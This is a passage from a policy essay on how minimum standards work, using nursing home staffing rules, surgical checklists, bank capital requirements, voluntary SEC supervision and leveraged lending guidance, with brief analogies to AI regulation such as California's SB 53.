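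So there is some truth in the objection. The pattern was sharper in New Mexico and Vermont, which introduced minimums for total nursing hours at about the same time. Homes below the new minimum added about 0.31 hours per resident per day, and homes more than 10 percent above it cut about 0.30. The two groups were almost the same size, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Some of this may be a statistical artefact, because homes with unusually high or low staffing in one period tend to be closer to average in the next. The better-staffed homes did no worse afterwards on four measures of care, including the use of physical restraints.

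A staffing minimum can be worthwhile even if average staffing doesn't change, provided an extra hour of care helps residents more in a badly staffed home than in a well-staffed one. That seems likely, since the first aide on a ward feeds people who would otherwise go hungry, while the tenth may mostly shorten the wait for help. But residents of a well-staffed home that cuts its staff would still get less care.

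Evidence also suggests that minimums don't always determine staffing at better nursing homes. The Center for Medicare Advocacy reports that staffing did not fall when Missouri abolished its minimum. If homes had been employing only as many staff as the law required, at least some would probably have cut back.

### What an hour of care counts as

Chen and Grabowski also found that homes relied more on aides relative to professional nurses, because an hour from any member of the direct care staff counted equally toward the minimums. Homes employed fewer cleaners, kitchen staff and other people who don't provide direct care.

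The costs explain why. Suppose a home with 100 residents is half an hour per resident short of the daily minimum, so it has to add 50 hours of care a day. Those hours cost $1,000 with aides at $20 an hour and $2,250 with registered nurses at $45, and the regulator gives the home no extra credit for using nurses. If the home then dismisses some cleaners to save money, the aides may end up cleaning, and residents get less extra care than the staffing records show.

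Residents still seem to have benefited overall. Inspectors issued fewer citations for severe problems, and some conditions that need intensive nursing improved. *Do Minimum Quality Standards Improve Quality?* used national data from 1996 to 2005 and found that raising the minimum for licensed nurses by half an hour per resident per day improved the quality of care by 25 percent, mainly because low-quality homes got better. But minimums for direct-care staff in general had no significant effect on quality, possibly because homes found ways around them.

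States still disagree about what should count. Florida requires 3.6 hours of direct care, and until the legislature changed the law in 2022, nursing assistants had to provide 2.5 of them. Peterson and Jester (2025) explain in *Reducing minimum direct care staffing requirements in Florida nursing homes* that nursing assistants now have to provide only 2 hours and licensed nurses 1, while other staff, such as feeding assistants, may supply the remaining 0.6. A home can therefore meet the same total with less nursing.

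### The 2024 federal staffing rule

In May 2024 CMS set the first national minimum for total nursing hours in nursing homes of 3.48 per resident per day, including 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from aides. Each home would also have needed a registered nurse on site at all times. Because the rule set separate minimums for registered nurses and aides, a home could not have met it by hiring aides alone.

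The rule never took effect. Two federal courts struck down its main provisions in 2025, and in July of that year Congress barred CMS from enforcing them until the end of September 2034. CMS then repealed them in December. CMS's *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025) gives several reasons:

- Rural and tribal homes struggle to recruit nurses, and some might have closed, even though the rule allowed exemptions.
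- The same figures applied everywhere, regardless of how ill a home's residents were or how many nurses lived nearby.
- CMS no longer believed that the figures followed from the best reading of the law.

The American Health Care Association, which represents nursing homes and brought one of the lawsuits, said homes would have had to hire "an additional 100,000 caregivers that simply don't exist", as Span reports in *These 3 policy moves are likely to change health care*. A minimum that firms cannot meet could do harm, for example by forcing nursing homes to close and reducing the care available.

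The evidence from state minimums is more reassuring. Werner and colleagues examined nearly 6,900 homes in 22 states over 14 years. According to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania institute that Werner directs, they found that mandates raised staffing without causing closures. Homes' labour costs rose by about $273,000 a year, but their net patient revenue rose by $546,000. Werner called the revenue increase a bit of a mystery. LeadingAge, an association of care providers, points out that the researchers did not check whether homes had cut housekeeping, meals or activities, or turned away patients whose insurance paid less. Chen and Grabowski's findings make cuts to those services a plausible explanation.

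The state results also provide little evidence about the hardest part of the federal rule, which is having a registered nurse on duty at all hours. Under the state mandates, homes mainly added practical nurses and aides, who have less training than registered nurses. A remote home might be able to hire another aide but not find a registered nurse for every night shift.

CMS estimated that the repeal would save about $5.5 billion a year. Werner's team had projected that the rule would save about 13,000 lives a year. If both figures are right, the rule would have cost roughly $420,000 per life saved, which is far less than American regulators are normally willing to spend. But many nursing home residents are near the end of their lives, so some of those 13,000 people might have lived only a few months longer.

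The repeal brought back an older requirement to have a registered nurse on duty for at least eight consecutive hours a day. It also kept each home's duty to assess the resources its residents need, as Manatt's *Trump Administration Repeals Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* explains. For total nursing hours, the government removed the performance requirement and kept the process requirement. Each home decides how much is enough, although an inspector can still disagree. Federal law is again close to the arrangement AI companies have under California's SB 53.

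### Whether a mandate only buys paperwork

Another objection is that people will document whatever the law requires without changing what they do. The best-known test of this involves the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm the patient's identity, for example, and count the sponges.

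Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced a surgical safety checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, and found that deaths fell by almost half. Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist, and Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared patient outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each adopted it, with more than 100,000 operations in each period.

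| Outcome | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11% | 7% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither of the Ontario changes was statistically significant. If deaths had fallen by the same proportion as in the first study, the rate would have dropped to about 0.38 percent. The Ontario study was easily large enough to detect a drop of that size, but it could not rule out a smaller benefit. If real, the drop from 0.71 to 0.65 percent would mean 60 fewer deaths for every 100,000 operations.

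Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that the surgical teams had probably not really used the checklist. Ontario's hospitals had reported nearly perfect compliance, and The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* describes doubts about those reports. A nurse can tick all 19 boxes after the operation even if the team never stopped to talk. Three months may also be too short for teams to change their habits.

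The compliance figures from the first study support Leape's explanation. Haynes and colleagues recorded whether teams carried out six basic safety steps. Teams completed all six in 34 percent of operations before the checklist was introduced, and in only about 57 percent with it. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* points out that the results improved without complete adherence. Researchers measured compliance in that study, whereas Ontario's hospitals reported their own.

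But the first study may also have exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison group, the staff knew that researchers were watching, and patients' outcomes may have improved for other reasons. The death rate at the four hospitals in richer countries, including one in Toronto, was lower to begin with and fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, which could have been chance. Ontario's hospitals probably had less room to improve than the average hospital in the first study. *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada: Overpromised or Underdelivered?*, a follow-up article by Urbach's team, includes both explanations in its subtitle.

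The two studies show that a compliance rate near 100 percent is weak evidence of better care when the hospitals being judged supply the figure. The studies don't establish how much of the gap came from false compliance. Ontario could have learned much more by sending observers into a random sample of operations than by relying on the hospitals' own reports.

### Inspections, fines and ratings

Outside inspectors can be misled too. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) used daily payroll records to study how American nursing homes respond to their yearly inspection. On the peak day of the response, nurses at an average home worked about 10 extra hours in total, and nursing assistants nearly 7. Homes also admitted fewer patients and temporarily sent more residents to hospital, which left more staff for each remaining resident. Almost all of these changes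 disappeared as soon as the inspection ended.

An inspector therefore sees a home at its best. The inspections are still useful for comparing homes, since patients in homes with above-average ratings were about 5 percent less likely to die within 90 days. But they are a poor way to check whether a home meets a fixed minimum all year. Payroll records are better for that because they cover every day. An AI developer could similarly take more care during a scheduled audit, which is a reason to give auditors continuous access to its test logs.

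Even accurate records don't help if nursing homes face no consequences for falling below the minimum. *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality?* (Bowblis and Brunt, 2024) found that total nursing hours rose by 4.8 percent after California raised its minimum again in 2018, to 3.5 hours with at least 2.4 from aides. Yet only about 70 percent of homes met the new requirement for aides. KFF Health News reported that more than two-thirds of New York's homes were below that state's minimums in late 2023.

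New York's minimum for nursing home staffing took effect in April 2022, but the state imposed its first fines only in 2026. London Loves Business' *Trial Attorney David Oddo on the cost of nursing home neglect* reports that the state has fined 45 homes more than $8 million, at $2,000 for each day of violation, while roughly 300 homes fell short. With about 15 percent of those homes fined, the expected penalty is $300 a day, so a home that cut its costs by $800 a day by employing too few aides would still expect to save money. The industry replies that many homes cannot find enough staff, whatever the fine, which may be true in some counties.

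Stricter enforcement can increase compliance with a legal minimum even when the minimum stays the same. Nursing homes already had to have a registered nurse on duty for eight hours every day. In 2018 CMS kept that requirement but announced that it would take one star off the public staffing rating of any home that went without a registered nurse for seven or more days in a quarter. *Assessing the impact of enforcement and compliance with minimum staffing standards* (2022) compared homes at risk of losing a star with others and found that compliance and staffing both rose. It also found that having a registered nurse there every day improved several aspects of care.

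Chen and Dillender found a similar difference among 14 types of inspection citations. Some led to lasting improvements in the care that inspectors had criticised, but those with less precise criteria and lower fines had little effect. A minimum is therefore most likely to change practice if it measures something that matters to patients, and if someone other than the provider checks it often enough to make violations expensive.

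## Finance: capital requirements, voluntary supervision and guidance

A capital requirement sets how much loss a bank must be able to absorb relative to the risks it has taken, much as a nursing home's staffing minimum sets hours of care relative to the number of residents. Capital is the difference between what a bank owns and what it owes. When borrowers fail to repay, the bank's assets lose value but its debts stay the same, so its capital absorbs the loss. If losses exceed its capital, the bank can't repay everyone in full.

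### How a capital ratio works

Suppose a bank owns $100 million of assets and owes $94 million to depositors and other lenders, which leaves $6 million of capital. Regulators weight each asset by its risk, because a government bond is less likely to lose value than a loan to a company. Euromoney's *Basel I* gives the weights in the first international rules as zero for government debt, 50 percent for mortgages and 100 percent for company loans.

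| Asset | Value ($ million) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 20 | 0% | 0 |
| Mortgages | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Company loans | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Total | 100 | | 60 |

The bank's capital ratio is 10 percent (6 ÷ 60). With a minimum of 8 percent, it needs $4.8 million of capital and has $1.2 million to spare. If $2 million of its company loans become worthless, its capital falls to $4 million and its ratio to 6.9 percent (4 ÷ 58). It can then ask shareholders for more money, or return to 8 percent (4 ÷ 50) by selling $8 million of company loans for cash, which has a weight of zero.

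This is a performance requirement, since the bank can reach 8 percent in any way it likes. But the protection depends on the weights. Capital of $6 million can support either $75 million of company loans or $150 million of mortgages. An 8 percent fall in the value of the loans would wipe out that capital, but so would a 4 percent fall in the value of the mortgages. If mortgages are riskier than their weight implies, a bank can meet the minimum and still be fragile.

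### The Basel accord of 1988

Goodhart (2011), in *Capital adequacy and the Basel Accord of 1988*, writes that in the 1970s continental European countries tended to require risk-weighted capital ratios, while the "Anglo-Saxon" countries had no formal ratio.

A committee of banking supervisors from leading economies, based in Basel, Switzerland, had met regularly since 1975. According to BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, the Latin American debt crisis of the early 1980s made the committee's members worry that the main international banks were losing capital as their risks grew. They also wanted to stop banks in countries with lenient rules from having an unfair advantage. If one country had raised its minimum capital requirement alone, its banks might have lost business to foreign banks, much as an AI company that pauses alone may lose customers to competitors.

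In July 1988 the central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries approved a minimum capital requirement of 8 percent of risk-weighted assets, to apply by the end of 1992. The Basel Committee can't make law, so each country had to write the minimum into its own rules. Almost every country with internationally active banks did so, including many outside the group. In September 1993 the committee confirmed that the group's main international banks were meeting the minimum.

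The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision set minimum capital requirements before it could measure every risk. Its *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) dealt almost entirely with credit risk, the danger that borrowers won't repay. The committee added a requirement for market risks, such as falling share prices, in 1996. Regulators can therefore set a useful minimum for part of a problem before they agree on how to measure the rest. However, banking regulators had long records of bad loans to work from, and AI regulators have nothing similar for catastrophes.

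Later refinements introduced a new weakness, because a strict numerical standard gives less protection if the firm supplies the measurement, as with Boeing's assumption about pilots' reactions. The 1996 amendment let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed for market risks, and the second Basel accord, in 2004, let supervisors approve more such methods. During the financial crisis of 2007–09, many people stopped believing the ratios that banks reported. The committee's own studies found worrying variation in how banks calculated their risk-weighted assets. Reforms agreed in 2017 limit how far a bank's own models can reduce its requirement.

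### A requirement and a recommendation for the same bank

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area and normally sets two capital figures for each one every year. The Pillar 2 requirement is binding and covers risks that the general minimum misses. The Pillar 2 guidance is a non-binding recommendation to hold more capital on top of that, so that the bank could survive a severe crisis. The ECB's *Capital* (2021) explains that, to set the guidance, supervisors start from a stress test, which estimates how much capital the bank would lose in a bad downturn, and then apply their own judgement. The Lithuanian bank Artea bankas (2025) announced a requirement of 2.55 percent and guidance of 1.75 percent.

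Banks must also hold several legal buffers, which come on top of the requirement and below the guidance. The table's 2026 averages come from the ECB's *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025), except for the buffer figure, which is the total minus the other layers.

| Layer | Share of risk-weighted assets | Running total | Binding? | If capital falls below the running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
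| General minimum | 8% | 8% | Yes | Supervisors must act |
| Pillar 2 requirement | 2.1% | 10.1% | Yes | Supervisors must act |
| Buffers | 4.4% | 14.5% | Yes | Limits on dividends and similar payments |
| Pillar 2 guidance | 1.1% | 15.6% | No | Closer supervision and pressure to rebuild capital |

GlobalCapital's *Pillar 2* explains that the ECB separated guidance from requirements to clarify when a weak bank faces legal consequences. Falling below the guidance doesn't automatically trigger legal action, but Danièle Nouy, who then chaired the ECB's supervisory board, said it would lead to "intensified supervision and institution-specific measures". The ECB has asked two banks below their guidance to take "remedial actions", according to GlobalCapital's *ECB*.

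So a bank can't safely ignore the guidance, although supervisors have more freedom to decide how strictly to apply it. During the coronavirus pandemic, the ECB kept the minimum requirements in force but let banks operate below their guidance and buffers until at least the end of 2022, so that they could absorb losses and keep lending.

The ECB relies on non-binding guidance almost as much as on binding requirements. For 2027, the average Pillar 2 requirement is 1.2 percent and the average guidance is 1.1 percent, counting only the highest-quality capital, according to Libnanews' *Banks* (2026). Setting figures for each bank also avoids one of the objections to the American staffing rule for nursing homes, which was that it set the same minimum however ill a home's residents were.

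Banks hold more capital than the minimum. In mid-2025 their capital averaged 20.2 percent of risk-weighted assets, while requirements and guidance together came to 15.7 percent. Supervision probably explains only part of the gap, because investors also prefer to lend to banks with plenty of capital.

### Voluntary supervision of investment banks

In the United States, a 1999 law left no regulator with clear power over the parent companies of the largest investment banks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulated only their brokerage subsidiaries, so in 2004 it created a programme to supervise the whole group if the parent company consented. The five largest all joined: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley.

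They had good reason to volunteer, because the EU had begun to require supervision of whole financial groups, and American firms without it faced restrictions on their European business. The SEC Office of Inspector General's audit *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) adds that the programme let participating firms use a more favourable method to calculate their brokerages' capital.

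In return, each company accepted inspections, regular reporting and a minimum capital ratio of 10 percent, calculated under the Basel rules. It also had to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to get through a year without new unsecured loans. The programme had specific minimums and an outside assessor, which most voluntary AI guidance lacks. But a company could withdraw at any time, as the companies that signed the White House Accord can.

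In the week of 10 March 2008, rumours spread that Bear Stearns was running out of cash. Lenders and clients pulled back, and its pool of liquid assets fell from $12 billion to $2 billion in two days, according to then SEC chairman Christopher Cox's *Address to the Security Traders 12th Annual Washington Conference* (2008). On 16 March JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy the company, with financial support from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

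The inspector general published the audit in September. By its own figures, which the auditors did not recalculate, Bear Stearns had met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements throughout, including during its final week. The auditors also found that SEC staff had noticed several dangers without making the company reduce them:

- Its holdings of mortgage securities had grown for years and at times exceeded its own internal limits.
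- Its risk managers were short of staff, sat close to the traders they were supposed to check, and sometimes lacked expertise in mortgage securities.
- It had borrowed heavily, so that its assets were about 33 times its shareholders' capital.

The SEC approved four of the five companies, including Bear Stearns, before it finished inspecting them. It also let the companies' internal auditors do important work that the programme's rules assigned to external auditors.

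The auditors' expert found no sign that staff had required or even informally pressed Bear Stearns to raise more capital before March 2008. Staff acted as though they had no mandate to do so while the firm's capital ratio was above 10 percent. The supervisor would in effect ask for no more than the minimum, even though under the Basel rules supervisors should expect banks to operate above it.

### How a failing company met the minimum

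A company whose assets are 33 times its capital has capital worth about 3 percent of its assets. A 3 percent fall in their value is enough to wipe it out. Yet it can report a capital ratio of 10 percent if its assets have an average risk weight of 30 percent. For example, $100 billion of assets would count as $30 billion, and $3 billion of capital is 10 percent of that. (This is a simplification, because the Basel ratio counts some forms of capital that the 33-to-1 figure leaves out.)

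The SEC's programme set no limit on total assets relative to capital. Older rules had required the brokerage subsidiaries either to keep their debt below 15 times their capital or to pass a different test. Those rules did not cover the parent companies, so the figures of 15 and 33 are not directly comparable.

The liquidity requirement had a similar flaw. It was based on the assumption that lenders might refuse unsecured loans for a year but would still lend against good collateral. In March 2008, lenders refused to lend even against good collateral. Bear Stearns had held as much as $21 billion of liquid assets earlier that month, about four times the $5 billion it needed.

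The SEC blamed Bear Stearns's collapse on a sudden loss of confidence, and Cox thought that even a larger company with less debt might have been defenceless. The inspector general considered it "entirely possible" that lenders lost confidence because the firm had too little capital for its business, but the audit was not designed to determine why the firm collapsed.

The third Basel accord, agreed in 2010, added minimums for both quantities. A bank now needs enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of stress, and its capital must be at least 3 percent of its total exposure, regardless of risk weights. A 3 percent minimum still permits exposure of about 33 times capital, close to Bear Stearns' figure, although the new measure also counts risks that don't appear on the balance sheet. The ECB can ask banks for more than the minimum, and Becker (2026), in *EZB*, reports that the ECB has set binding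 leverage requirements for 14 banks and made non-binding recommendations to five.

### Whether the programme failed because it was voluntary

Cox ended the programme on 26 September 2008, the day the inspector general released the audit. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that the companies' freedom to leave had "diminished the perceived mandate" of the programme and weakened it.

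By then, none of the five remained an independent investment bank under the SEC's supervision. Lehman Brothers had filed for bankruptcy and Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell itself to Bank of America, as American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report* recounts. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies, which put them under the Federal Reserve's compulsory supervision.

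The audit partly supports Cox. Supervisors who think a company might leave have a reason not to demand much, and SEC staff behaved as if they could not ask for more capital. But all five companies were still in the programme when Bear Stearns collapsed, and they could have lost business in Europe by leaving, so the threat to leave may have been weaker than Cox suggested.

Making the programme compulsory would not have been enough, because Bear Stearns met its requirements. Ordinary banks already had to follow the Basel minimums, and the BIS acknowledges that they too entered the crisis with too much debt and too little liquidity. Cox also had a reason to prefer his explanation, which moved much of the blame from the SEC to Congress. Legal authority might have encouraged staff to act on the dangers they noticed, but they would still have had to look beyond the two figures Bear Stearns was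 meeting.

### Guidance that banks found hard to ignore

In March 2013 the three main American bank regulators issued guidance on leveraged lending, which means lending to companies that already have a lot of debt, often to finance a takeover. Under this guidance, which was not legally binding, a loan would raise concerns in most industries if it left the borrower with debts of more than six times its yearly earnings (before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation).

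Suppose a company earns $100 million a year and a buyer wants it to borrow $700 million. The guidance did not forbid a bank from making the loan, but examiners reviewing the bank's lending standards, risk ratings and reserves would have the guidance's figure in mind. The bank could lend $600 million with little objection, or lend $700 million and prepare to defend the decision. It could hardly lend $900 million and claim to have followed the guidance. A developer, by contrast, can choose almost any risk tolerance and still claim to follow NIST's framework.

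The best evidence that banks changed their lending comes from opponents of the leveraged lending guidance. Mayer Brown's *Leveraged lending guidance withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025) reports that members of a House committee complained in November 2025 that the guidance had made bank credit harder to obtain. Two of the regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), withdrew it on 5 December. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC rescind old guidance and provide eight lending points* (2025) reports that they considered it "overly restrictive" and believed it had contributed to a fall in banks' market share.

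These critics had an interest in emphasising the guidance's effects, and lenders outside the banking system may also have grown for other reasons. Still, the critics' complaint would make little sense if banks had felt free to ignore the guidance. The guidance seems to have influenced banks' decisions more than the SEC's programme influenced Bear Stearns, even though Bear Stearns had formally agreed to supervision. The examiners pressed banks about the risk that worried them, while the SEC's staff did not press Bear Stearns about mortgages or debt.

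If guidance works like a rule, however, regulators can avoid the safeguards that apply to rules. The House members argued that the regulators had broken the law by not submitting the guidance to Congress, which can reject new rules. They also complained that examiners kept enforcing it after the GAO had ruled on its status and the agencies had issued rules on the limited role of guidance. The objection is reasonable even if the figure of six was sensible.

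Banks must now manage leveraged loans according to general principles of safe and sound lending. The OCC's *Leveraged Lending* (2025) tells examiners to keep checking underwriting and reserves in a way that suits each bank's size and risk, but they no longer have a numerical benchmark. The Federal Reserve, the third regulator, had not withdrawn the guidance when White & Case's *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance* was published.

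### How the ECB enforced similar guidance

The ECB published its own guidance in 2017. White & Case's *Greater flexibility for leveraged lending?* says it was formerly aligned with the American version, with a normal limit of six times earnings and exceptions that a bank has to justify. The limit alone did not keep such loans exceptional. Allen & Overy's *ECB warns banks that failure to comply with leveraged lending guidance* reports that by 2022 about half of new leveraged lending was "highly leveraged", a category that includes debts above six times earnings.

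The ECB wrote to banks' chief executives that March, warning that continued shortcomings could lead to capital charges. For 2026 it imposed an extra binding capital requirement on six banks because they had made too little progress in managing these loans. This averages 0.16 percent of risk-weighted assets. At that rate, a bank with €100 billion of such assets needs another €160 million of capital. The bank keeps that money but has to raise it from shareholders or retain it from profits.

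More recently, the ECB has tried to clarify the status of its advice. In June 2026 the ECB (2026) announced that it had reviewed about 130 supervisory documents, discontinued around 40, and classified the rest in a way that emphasises they are not binding. It expects to finish reviewing the leveraged lending guidance by the end of the year.

*ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* (Huertas, Weiss and Schmidt, 2026) explains that supervisors should no longer respond merely because a bank departs from a guide. They should identify the risk the departure creates and connect their concern to the law. But the bank will still need evidence that its own approach works, and replying that the guidance is non-binding won't be enough. British workplace codes and American aviation circulars work in a similar way.

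### Where the loans went

American regulators concluded that their guidance had also increased lending by firms they did not supervise. If a bank will lend only $600 million to the company in the earlier example, an investment fund can lend it the full $700 million.

Looking only at the banks can be misleading. In an invented example, banks make 100 loans above the limit each year before the guidance, and funds make 20. Afterwards, banks make 40 and funds make 70. The banks have cut these loans by 60 percent, but the total has fallen only from 120 to 110, or about 8 percent.

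The shift may still be worthwhile. If a fund's investors have agreed not to withdraw their money for several years, the fund can't suffer the kind of run that destroyed Bear Stearns. The government also doesn't insure those investors as it insures bank depositors. But bank examiners don't review the fund's loans, and some of the risk returns to the banks if they lend to the fund. The guidance could therefore have protected banks without making the borrowing companies much safer.

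The Basel committee reduced this problem among banks by getting nearly every country with large international banks to adopt the same minimum. This did not help with firms that weren't banks, and the American investment banks came under compulsory group supervision only after the crisis had destroyed or transformed them.

An AI rule that applies mainly to the largest developers, as California's does, could have the same gap. If a covered developer's safeguards block a request, the user may be able to switch to a capable model from a smaller company or download one. To tell whether a minimum standard had reduced misuse, a regulator would need to know how many users had switched, as well as how well the covered developers had complied.
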